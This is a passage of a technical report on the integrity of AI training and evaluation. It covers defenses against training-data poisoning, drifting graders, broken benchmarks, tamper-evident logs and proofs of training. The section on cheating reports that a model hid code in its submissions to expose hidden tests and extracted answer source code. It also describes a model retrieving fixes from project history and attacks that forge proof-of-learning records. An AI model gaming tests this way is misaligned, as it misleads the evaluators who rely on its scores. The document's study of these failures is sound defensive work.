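These thresholds are specific to particular behaviours and training set-ups. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that a more complex behaviour needed far more examples than a fixed response to a phrase, and that a language model checking the dataset could find some of the poisoned items. So 250 is not the minimum for every attack, and a dataset with fewer poisoned items isn't necessarily safe.

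### Limiting influence without finding the bad items

Even if nobody can find the bad items, developers can train in a way that limits how much a given number of bad items can affect the model. One approach, partition voting, divides the data into separate groups by a fixed rule, trains one model on each group, and decides each answer by a vote among the models' outputs.

An added document belongs to one group, so it can change at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up and cuts the lead by two. If the lead is 50 votes, 24 bad documents can't change the answer, and 25 can at most produce a tie.

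If the rule that assigns documents to groups depends on their text, altering a document can move it to another group, which affects two models. A lead of 50 then withstands only about 12 alterations. Assigning documents by a permanent identifier avoids this by keeping each altered document in its original group.

The proof holds even if the current data already contain errors, whether accidental or deliberate. If today's vote has a lead of 50, replacing up to 24 bad documents with the correct ones wouldn't change the answer.

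Training all the models need not take more computation than training one model on all the data, since each sees only a small part. But every model has to answer every question, and each is weaker because it has less data. To guarantee an answer against 250 added documents, the lead must exceed 500 votes, so developers need at least 501 models that all agree. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 501 models gives each about 520 million. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while the full dataset is enough for one with 13 billion, 500 times as many.

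Long answers are also harder to guarantee. If the models vote on each token, the guarantee covers a whole answer only if the winning token has a large enough lead at every position. If each token has a 99% chance of such a lead, independently of the others, fewer than 1% of 500-token answers are fully covered.

#### Votes by month

Limiting the number of bad items does little against someone who can post thousands of documents in a day. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, instead limit the time available to the attacker. They assume that each item has a record of when it became available, which an attacker can't backdate. Developers train one model per month, and the latest models vote.

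If 24 models vote and each is trained on a different month of data, an attack that began three months ago affects at most three votes, even if it added a million documents. If each model is trained on n consecutive months, an attack that lasted τ months can affect up to τ + n − 1 models. For example, a two-month attack can affect up to four models if each is trained on three months of data.

Wang and Feizi tested this on about 192,000 headlines from the news site HuffPost, which a program had to sort into 41 categories. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54% of the time. Voting among 24 monthly models kept most of this accuracy. For a sizeable share of headlines, it also guaranteed that an attack could not change the answer if it had begun no more than 8 to 11 months earlier, or had lasted no more than 6 to 9 months.

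The method requires little extra training for a company that already trains a new model every month. Its main weakness is that old models go out of date. It also gives no protection against sufficiently slow corruption. With 24 one-month models, even a unanimous vote can't guarantee an answer against an attack or unnoticed software fault that lasted 13 months, because either could have changed more than half the votes.

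The experiment's models were also very different from current language models. All the monthly models shared RoBERTa, an older language model already trained by someone else, and each added only a small classifier. Sharing RoBERTa reduced the compute needed for voting, but the guarantee doesn't cover errors in RoBERTa's own training data. Developers who fine-tune many copies of one large model would have the same problem with that model's training data. They would also need trustworthy dates for billions of documents. A cryptographic hash can later show that a stored date hasn't changed, but not that it was correct.

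#### The group bound from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the effect of each item through random noise. In the simplest form, a training method satisfies it with parameter ε if adding or removing one item multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Applying this limit once for each of k items gives

P(outcome with the k items) ≤ e^(kε) × P(outcome without them)

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of developing some bad behaviour on clean data. With ε = 0.1, adding 25 bad documents can raise that chance to at most 1.2%. The bound weakens quickly as the number of items grows:

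| Added items | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 times | 1.1 times | 2.7 times |
| 25 | 1.3 times | 12 times | 70 billion times |
| 250 | 12 times | 70 billion times | about 10¹⁰⁸ times |

A factor of 70 billion guarantees nothing, since no probability can exceed 100%. To keep the factor for 250 documents below 10, ε must be below about 0.009. The version developers generally use for neural networks also allows a small extra probability, δ, and that allowance grows with the number of items too.

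The training program clips each item's gradient separately, sums the clipped gradients, and adds random noise to the total. A smaller ε requires more noise or fewer training steps. Larger batches reduce the noise relative to the signal but require more computation. Unlike voting, this method produces one model, so answering questions takes no more computation than usual. At the scale of current language models, it is difficult to make ε small enough for a useful bound on hundreds of documents without losing too much accuracy.

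The guarantee can fail to apply even when ε is small. If the guarantee covers single documents and a faulty program damages a million of them, k is a million. An attacker's long document also counts as several items if its parts are treated separately.

Voting and differential privacy limit the influence of good documents as well as bad ones. A defense that prevents 250 poisoned documents from teaching a model to respond to a trigger may also prevent 250 accurate documents from teaching it about a rare disease. These guarantees therefore suit a small model with a narrow task, such as a spam filter, better than a general language model that needs to learn rare facts.

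## Drifting graders and changed tests in evaluation records

A difference between two test scores reflects a change in the model only if the test itself has stayed the same. Seven parts of it have to stay fixed:

| Part of the test | A change that can move the score |
|---|---|
| Items | Harder tasks replace easy ones |
| Answer key | Someone corrects a wrong answer |
| Grader | A new version of a language model takes over the scoring |
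| Prompt | The instructions no longer ask for step-by-step reasoning |
| Tools | The model can now search the web |
| Compute limit | The model can write ten times as many tokens |
| Rules for excluding runs | Crashed runs now count as failures |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* illustrates the detail this requires. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems that Epoch, a research organization, uses to test AI models. Epoch publishes the full prompt, the version numbers of the eight extra software libraries a model can use, and a limit of 30 seconds for each run of the model's code. A model that has used 660,000 tokens must submit an answer, and the test ends at 1,000,000 tokens. Hardware can matter too, since a program that finishes in 25 seconds on one machine may take 35 on another and exceed the time limit. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench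 Pro* documents the machines used because they may affect coding scores.

Developers who have to change a setting can run one unchanged model under both the old and the new setting and record the difference.

A change of format can look like a loss of ability. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first version, the share of GPT-4's programs that they could run directly fell from 52% to 10%. But the June model had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers submitted the marks along with the code, so even correct programs failed.

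They also reported that GPT-4's accuracy in recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Every number in that test was prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tested numbers that were not prime, and found that neither version could do the task, because the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime". The model's behaviour had changed, which mattered to anyone whose software relied on the old format, but the scores exaggerated the decline.

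A program that extracts answers from a model's output is therefore part of the grader. If developers store the raw output, they can fix the program and extract the answers again. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of language models debate which of two answers was better, and accuracy appeared to rise by up to 32 percentage points. But their program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and it didn't store the raw responses or record which ones were unreadable. As a result, they can't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

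### A grader that becomes stricter

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and its grader accepts 95% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. If a is the model's true accuracy, r the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the expected score is

s = ar + (1 − a)f = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59%

If the grader drifts until it accepts only 90% of correct answers, the score becomes 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 56%, although the model hasn't changed. If the drift is spread over a year, the score falls by a quarter of a point a month, which few benchmarks are large enough to detect.

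Two drifts can also hide each other. If the grader meanwhile begins to accept 12.5% of wrong answers, the score returns to 59%, even though the grader now misjudges 11% of all answers instead of 5%.

Developers who know the grader's error rates can solve the equation for the true accuracy:

a = (s − f)/(r − f)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With a score of 56% and the current rates, the formula gives 0.51/0.85, or 60%. With the old rates it gives 0.51/0.90, or 57%, so the correction works only if somebody keeps measuring the rates. If people measure r on 100 correct answers, their estimate has a typical error of 3 points, which alone makes the corrected accuracy uncertain by about 2 points. The rates may also differ between models, because a grader can be better at recognizing correct answers in a familiar style.

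Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the grader's average score with a small random sample of human scores, as the monitor by Zhang, Cai and colleagues does. It doesn't require estimating the two rates separately. Suppose the grader accepts 56% of 10,000 outputs. People then check another 400 and accept 60.5% of them, while the grader accepts 56.5% of the same 400. The difference is 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 56% plus 4 points, or 60%.

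The typical error of this estimate is about 1.5 points, compared with 2.4 points for the 400 human scores alone. Reaching 1.5 points without the grader would take about 1,100 human scores. But a poor grader can make the estimate worse than using the human scores alone. If it accepts 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the typical error rises to 2.8 points. Later versions of the method prevent this by giving a poor grader less weight. All versions treat the human scores as correct, so a slow change in the reviewers' standards will shift the estimate too.

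### Rescoring stored outputs

If developers have kept old outputs, they can separate a change in the grader from a change in the model by scoring both sets of outputs with both graders:

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| January outputs | 59% | 56% |
| June outputs | 62% | 59% |

The full table shows that the model improved by three points and the grader became three points stricter. These changes cancel out in the original scores, which are 59% in both January and June. If the old grader is no longer available, the right-hand column is enough to compare the two models.

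Anyone who uses a grader over the internet risks losing access to it. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) notes that Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026, and recommends using one fixed version as the grader and reporting which one it was.

Rescoring shows that two graders differ, but not which is right. Anchor items with fixed human scores can show which is right, and they also help identify the cause of an alarm. Li's system, whose alarm rule is described in an earlier section, runs one monitor on new outputs and another on anchor items. A decline in the product can't affect scores on the anchor items. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of items after the main alarm, Li attributes the problem to the judge. Otherwise, a main alarm suggests a problem with the product.

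Li tested this rule by giving the judge a stricter prompt, which made a healthy product seem to decline. With a window of 300 items, the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 240 runs on summaries. If the judge and the product change at the same time, the rule flags only the judge, so a team still has to recheck the product after repairing the judge.

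### When a new version replaces a grader

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much an upgrade can move scores. He had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, three times each, and compared five pairs of older and newer models:

| Upgrade | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
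| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' scores drop sharply even if their writing hadn't changed. Developers often choose graders by how well their scores correlate with human scores, but checking the correlation wouldn't have revealed this drop, because subtracting 133 from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. The correlation was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 models.

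Rescoring 20 essays with the old and new versions detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change took about 100 essays. Correcting each version with 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, with a typical error of 6.6 points for any one set of essays. Sunkavalli tested these remedies after seeing the main results, and he accessed all the models through one company's platform, so other set-ups may need larger samples.

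Correcting the average doesn't make individual scores accurate. With 100 human-scored essays, subtracting each grader's average error reduced the typical error per essay only from 191 to 160 points. Averaging several scores from the same grader doesn't solve this either, because its errors tend to repeat. When Yang and colleagues took the majority of five verdicts from a small model instead of a single verdict, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

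*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three ways a grader upgrade can go wrong. The new grader may be stricter or more lenient overall, it may rank the items differently, or it may lose the ability to tell them apart. Zhang and Yang tested three upgrades of open models on 348 research proposals and found an example of each problem.

- The new Qwen model was mainly more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation.
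- The new Gemma model was stricter on weak proposals (by 0.80 standard deviations) and more lenient on strong ones (by 0.43). The average hardly moved, and no single correction could fix the individual scores.
- The new Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, so a person who read only the justifications might not have noticed.

Their most striking figure is that 59% of the top-ranked proposals changed when the new Mistral model replaced the old one. But much of this is ordinary noise. Zhang and Yang also scored the proposals twice with the same version, and their figures imply the following turnover in the top 30%:

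| Grader | Same version twice | Old version, then new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 25% | 37% |
| Gemma | 4% | 39% |
| Mistral | 45% | 59% |

By this measure, the Gemma upgrade disrupted the ranking the most. Comparing two versions of a grader also requires the same-version column, because without it random variation will look like drift.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new grader on 48 anchor items, using about 200 calls, before it goes into use. If the grader gives most items the same score, developers shouldn't use it. If the ranking has changed more than it does between two runs of the same version, they should rescore everything or keep the old grader. If only the level of the scores has changed, they can correct for it. The last two cases can be hard to separate. On the full set of proposals, the ranking changed more than noise would explain in all three upgrades, including the Qwen upgrade,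 which Zhang and Yang class as mainly a change of level.

Anchor items can also make a change look larger or smaller than it is if they aren't typical. After the Gemma upgrade, the grader looked stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on the other proposals. For an upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the shift was smaller on the anchors (0.45) than on the full set (0.73). Half of the 48 anchors were deliberately clean or flawed proposals. Anchors drawn at random from the real workload would give a better estimate of the average change, while hand-picked ones are better for checking whether the grader can still tell good proposals from bad ones.

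### Errors that were there from the start

Faulty test items lower scores more as models improve. If the tests for 30% of tasks reject every solution, a model that could otherwise solve 30% of all tasks loses 9 points, and one that could solve 90% loses 27. Progress then appears to slow down even though the faults haven't changed, and developers may not look for the cause until strong models keep failing the same items.

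SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, and a solution has to pass tests that the model can't see. Three engineers had checked every task before the set came out in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of the 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests require a function named "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

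The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose tasks that a strong model often failed. It represents 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. There may be more among the tasks they didn't check, particularly tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or solutions from memory. Such contamination can build up gradually, and OpenAI writes that scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. But it probed a few recent models rather than a series of older and newer ones, so its audit doesn't measure how fast the problem grew.

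OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best model had scored 80.3%, above the roughly 70% that would be possible if no solution could pass the broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

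FrontierMath had a similar problem with its answers and problem statements. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. One model's score from May therefore isn't comparable with another's from July. Epoch marked the change by calling the corrected set version 2, keeping version 1 available and rescoring some older models.

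#### A penalty in METR's curve

An analysis program can contain a standing error too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) explains that its program also penalized β², which made the curves too shallow. A strong model passes most of the available tasks, so a shallow curve can fit its results only if it crosses 50% at a longer task length. The error raised the time horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which exaggerated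 progress.

METR corrected the program on March 3, 2026, and recent models' time horizons fell by up to 20%. The penalty had not changed, but its effect on the newest results had grown as models approached the limits of the test. Because METR had stored the result of every attempt, it could recalculate all the time horizons without rerunning any models.

The corrected figures still depend heavily on reasonable choices about the analysis. When METR left out its public tasks, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7. When it counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the time horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this improved the model's results. With fewer failures on very short tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

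Of the faults in these revisions, only contamination is likely to have been gradual:

| Fault | Type |
|---|---|
| Tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject correct solutions | Standing error |
| Training on SWE-bench Verified's tasks and solutions | Probably gradual |
| Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro | Standing error |
| Wrong answers and faulty problems in FrontierMath | Standing error |
| Penalty in METR's program | Standing error with a growing effect |

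Gradual faults in evaluation records are not necessarily rare, but they are harder to find. Auditors can find a wrong answer key by examining it once, while finding a grader that has slowly become stricter requires outputs and scores from earlier dates.

### Three scores for one model

The rules for excluding runs can matter more than any of these errors. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts:

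| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. Counting those attempts as failures may underestimate the model if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly. If a record contained only the final number, later readers couldn't compare it with a result scored under another rule.

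Even with a fixed rule, the score depends on how much of the cheating METR finds. Suppose reviewers find 80% of cheating attempts, and every attempt they miss counts as a success. If a model cheats in 10% of its runs, the missed attempts add 2 percentage points to its score. If the next model cheats in 20%, the missed attempts add 4 points, so the score rises by 2 points without any improvement in ability.

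### Reading transcripts

The usual way to find cheating is to read the transcripts, which record each step a model took, including the commands it ran and their results. A pass or fail mark doesn't show whether the model solved the task or looked up the answer. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes an audit by Cursor, which makes programming tools. Cursor used an AI agent to read transcripts from SWE-Bench Pro and concluded that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked access to the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

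These figures are second-hand, and Cursor has a competing model, although that model's score also fell. If the figures are right, the model retrieved the fix in about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell only 14 points when it couldn't. It could apparently have solved most of those tasks without help. Marking every retrieved solution as a failure would have badly underestimated the model, and repeating the test with the loophole closed gave a better estimate of its ability than the transcripts alone.

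Reading every transcript is slow. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes about 1,000 runs per model, each with many steps. Language models, keyword searches and people first flag suspicious runs. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. The evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. This procedure limits false positives, but the reviewers don't see unflagged runs.

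Few organizations have published error rates for such reviews, although Anthropic did for its reward-hacking monitor, as described earlier. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro offers another comparison, but its reviewers looked for broken tasks rather than cheating. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents examined the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, while five engineers reviewed each task separately.

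The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. If the engineers were right, the agents and the researcher found at most 80% of the broken tasks that both groups reviewed. The agents and the researcher did worse at spotting tests that check too little. They named this as the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, while the engineers named it in 9.4%. Such tests raise scores, so missing them makes models look better than they are.

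The two reviews weren't fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automatic analysis after forming a first opinion. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed.

Reviewers can estimate how many cases a filter misses by also reading a random sample of the transcripts it passed. Suppose the filter flags 60 of 1,000 runs, and reviewers confirm cheating in 45 of them. They then read 100 of the other 940 at random and find two more cases. That suggests the filter missed about 19 cases in total, for a recall of about 70%. Because this estimate rests on only two missed cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 95%.

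The reviewers' standards may also change as they learn new tricks to look for, and a newer language model may flag more runs than its predecessor. Either change can make cheating seem to increase. A team can check for this as it does with annotators, by mixing unmarked old transcripts into each new batch.

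## Tamper-evident logs and proof of what a model was trained on

Rescoring January's outputs in June only works if nobody has changed the stored outputs since January. A cryptographic hash function makes this easy to check. It turns data of any length into a short string called a hash, often 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A team that saved the hash of its transcripts in January can check them in June by recomputing the hash and comparing the two, even if the transcripts take up a terabyte.

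Unlike the statistical checks in earlier sections, a hash comparison has no tolerance for small changes. The faulty job in the earlier label example would change the store's hash in its first week, and so would a single flipped label. But a legitimate correction also changes the hash, so someone has to record the reason for every change.

### A log with four records

Suppose a team logs a test score every month: 62% in January, 61% in February, 60% in March and 59% in April. In a hash chain, each hash covers one record and the hash before it:

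h₁ = H(January), h₂ = H(h₁, February), h₃ = H(h₂, March), h₄ = H(h₃, April)

If someone changes February's score, h₂, h₃ and h₄ all change. Anyone who saved the original h₄ can detect the edit by recomputing the chain. But to prove that February's record belongs to the log, the operator also has to supply every later record, which could mean nearly a million in a long log.

A Merkle tree needs far less. Let a, b, c and d be the hashes of the four records. The operator hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results:

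ab = H(a, b), cd = H(c, d), top hash = H(ab, cd)

To prove that February's record is in the log, the operator supplies only the hashes a and cd. The checker computes b from the record, ab from a and b, and the top hash from ab and cd, then compares the top hash with a saved copy. A proof for a log of four records needs two supplied hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million records needs 20, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 640 bytes.

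If the top hashes of two copies differ, an auditor can also use the tree to locate the change by comparing the hashes one level down, following the branch that differs, and repeating. Finding one changed record among a million takes about 20 steps.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added records, not rewritten old ones. In March, with three records, the top hash was H(ab, c). After adding April's record, the operator supplies ab, c and d. The checker uses ab and c to recompute March's top hash, and all three to recompute April's. If both match, the first three records are unchanged. If someone edited February's score in between, ab would change, and no set of hashes could match both top hashes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a protocol for logging the certificates that identify websites. By its formula, a consistency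 proof for a million records needs at most 21 hashes.

Tamper-evident logs depend on someone other than the operator keeping old top hashes. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that an operator who edits a record can recompute the whole tree, and the new tree will look valid to anyone who has no earlier top hash to compare it with.

### Different logs for different people

An operator could keep two logs, showing auditors one with February's true score and customers one with a better score. Each log is consistent with its own history, so both groups' checks succeed. Laurie and colleagues warn that their protocol's audits don't detect this, and that users must therefore trust the log operator unless another mechanism prevents the operator from keeping two logs.

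Outside witnesses can help prevent a log's operator from showing different versions of the log to different users. Each witness remembers the last top hash it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Users accept a top hash only if enough witnesses have signed it. The number required depends on how many witnesses might cheat. If there are five witnesses and users require three signatures, one dishonest witness can get two conflicting versions accepted, because two honest witnesses can sign each version while the dishonest one signs both. If users require four signatures, at least three witnesses have to cheat. Witnesses don't need to see the records, so they can protect confidential logs too.

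The system Crosby and Wallach describe in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* is designed to expose changes to events logged before the logger became dishonest, but after that point the logger can write false records and hash them correctly. Speed is less of a problem, since the system logged more than 1,750 events per second, or about 150 million a day.

### Integrity, completeness and truth

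A log can fail in three ways, and hashes protect against only one of them:

| Property | Example of a failure | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity: nobody has changed a record since it entered the log | Someone edits February's score in June | A top hash saved before June |
| Completeness: the log contains every event it should | A team runs a test five times and logs only the best score | An independent count of the runs |
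| Truth: the record describes what happened | A grader that has become too strict rejects a correct answer | Rescoring and anchor items |

Missing records can do as much damage as altered ones. If a model's true accuracy is 90% and a team tests it five times, each time on 500 new questions, but logs only the best run, the logged score will be about 1.6 percentage points too high on average. Every hash in the log will still be correct, and the score will match the result of that run.

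Laurie and colleagues use signed timestamps to encourage complete logs. The log operator gives a timestamp to whoever submits a certificate, and browsers can refuse certificates that come without one. The holder can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the operator can't supply it, the timestamp is evidence against the operator. An organization that runs AI evaluations could do something similar by releasing the test questions only after the developer has logged the start of a run. If the developer then didn't report the result, the log would still show that the run had started.

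### Gaps in monitoring data

Gaps in monitoring data usually have more ordinary causes than tampering, such as a full disk or a program that discards records when it is busy. If a server numbers its events, a jump from 4,816 to 4,818 shows that one is missing. But an event lost before it gets a number leaves no gap, and if the newest events are missing, the log looks as though nothing has happened since the last recorded event. A regular closing record, such as "last event today: 90,412", makes missing events at the end detectable.

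An independent count can reveal missing log entries. If the program that distributes requests counted a million yesterday and the monitoring log contains 998,000, 0.2% are missing. The two counts must come from different points in the system, because a counter that reads the monitoring log will always match it. Totals can also match by accident if the log has lost 2,000 events and stored 2,000 others twice, so comparing request identifiers is better.

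Even a 0.2% loss can matter if it is concentrated in certain kinds of events. For example, a log that drops only the longest chains of thought may omit the cases a monitor needs to see. Separate event counts by length, server and model version would reveal such a pattern.

Operators can also send known test events through the system and check that they arrive. If they send one per minute, or 1,440 a day, and the system loses 0.2% of events at random, the chance that at least one test event is missing after a day is 1 − 0.998¹⁴⁴⁰, or 94%. At a loss rate of 0.002%, a test event goes missing only about once every 35 days. Short test events won't reveal a fault that affects only long events, so the test events have to include the rare types as well. If some of them contain behaviour that should raise an alarm, they also test the monitor.

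### Datasets that change after curation

Developers can treat a dataset as a log by hashing every item, building a Merkle tree from the hashes, and storing the top hash with each version, along with a list of what changed and why. This makes two of the hard cases from the beginning easy, because a reviewer can see that a labelling guideline changed in June and which of a benchmark's answer keys its maintainers corrected after January.

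Many large image datasets consist only of captions and web links, and each user downloads the pictures later. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that the pictures can change after the curators have checked them. Some of the links led to domains whose registration had expired, so anyone could buy one and put other pictures at the same addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would have been enough in 2022 to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images.

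If the curators publish a hash of each picture with its link, users can discard every download that doesn't match. They will also lose some good pictures, because when a website recompresses an image, its hash changes even though the image looks the same. A looser fingerprint that ignores small differences would keep these pictures, but an attacker could then make changes small enough to be ignored. Storing copies of the pictures avoids the problem, although copyright and storage costs often prevent this. In either case, curators need to compute the hashes when they check the pictures, because by a year later an attacker may have replaced a picture, and the hash would then match the replacement.

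### Replaying parts of a training run

A dataset's hash doesn't show that a developer trained on that dataset. The developer could publish the hash of a clean dataset and train on a different one. Repeating the whole training run would show whether the developer used the published dataset, but it takes as much compute as the original run. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes repeating only parts of the run.

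One method has the developer save the model's weights every k steps, along with the training settings and the order of the training items. A verifier loads one of these checkpoints, repeats the next k steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Chips and software introduce small differences, so the verifier accepts any result within a distance δ of the saved weights. To save work, the verifier repeats only the steps that changed the weights most in each pass through the data, since a forged record is likely to contain big jumps.

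Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to check work done on other people's computers. They argued that forging a record of training would take at least as much computation as the training itself. A year later, a team that included all of them showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2022) that it could take much less.

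The tolerance δ is one weakness that forgers can exploit, in the same way that gradual corruption gets past any other tolerance. In one previously proposed attack, the forger draws a straight line from invented starting weights to the weights of a stolen model, and places checkpoints along it so close together that each step is much smaller than δ. The forger also alters the training items so that replaying them hardly moves the weights. Every step then passes, although no training took place. The attack relied on the weights being allowed to differ by 10% after 100 steps. Fang and colleagues found that it failed when they changed these settings to 1% and 10 steps, but they then devised attacks that need less computation and also work with other settings.

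A forger who knows the rule for choosing which steps to check can also exploit it, by steering the verifier towards steps that don't reveal the forgery. A random choice is harder to exploit. But nobody has an accurate model of the noise in training, so nobody can prove that a verifier using a given δ will accept honest runs and reject forged ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably secure version requires a better theory of how neural networks learn.

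### Proof of training data

Proof-of-learning only has to stop forgeries that take less computation than training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) considers a developer who has trained on forbidden data and will use any feasible amount of computation to hide it.

The method makes the training order depend on the data. The developer hashes every item, joins the hashes, adds a freely chosen number and hashes the result to get a seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the items. Changing one character in one item produces a completely different order. A developer therefore can't craft items that push the model towards weights prepared in advance, because the effect of an item depends on the weights when the model trains on it, and nobody knows those weights until the whole dataset is fixed.

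A further test relies on short-term memorization. Language models do slightly better on text they have just trained on than on new text, and the advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure it as

memorization = (average loss on held-out items) − (loss on the item)

In a genuine training record, the model's memorization of each block of data is highest at the checkpoint right after it trained on that block. Fake checkpoints made by interpolating linearly between two models don't show this pattern. If a developer has joined the records of two different runs, memorization of all the earlier blocks stops abruptly at the join.

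The same measure can show that a developer skipped some of the data. The verifier sets a threshold so that 10% of held-out items show a smaller rise in memorization. If the model trained on a whole block, perhaps only 1% of the block's items fall below the threshold. If the developer skipped half of the block, 10% of the skipped items fall below it, as with held-out items, and the share for the whole block is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%. Dividing that share by 10% gives 55%, an upper limit on the skipped share that is close to the true 50%.

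Running these tests on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the training itself, not counting any replay. But memorization tests can't detect data that the developer added in secret, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. In an experiment with GPT-2, a small language model, Choi and colleagues added 5% extra text from GitHub to one of 18 blocks. The memorization test didn't detect the addition, but the weights changed by a suspicious amount during that block, and replaying the block confirmed that the record was false.

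That 5% was about 25 million tokens, almost 60 times as many as in the 250 documents that were enough to plant a behaviour in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect small additions like these. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training data, so nobody can hash the data in advance. And the developer has to show the verifier the data, the code and the weights.

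### Training Witnesses

A cryptographic proof of every update would leave nothing to chance, but such proofs are still too slow for large models. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine a hash chain with random replay instead. Their "witness" is a certificate about a training run, not an outside party that signs top hashes. A program on the developer's own machines writes it during training:

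1. Before each update, the program logs fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's state and the batch of data.
2. After the update, it logs fingerprints of the new weights and the new state.
3. It hashes these entries, and the result determines whether it will check the update. In the experiments, it checked 1% of updates.
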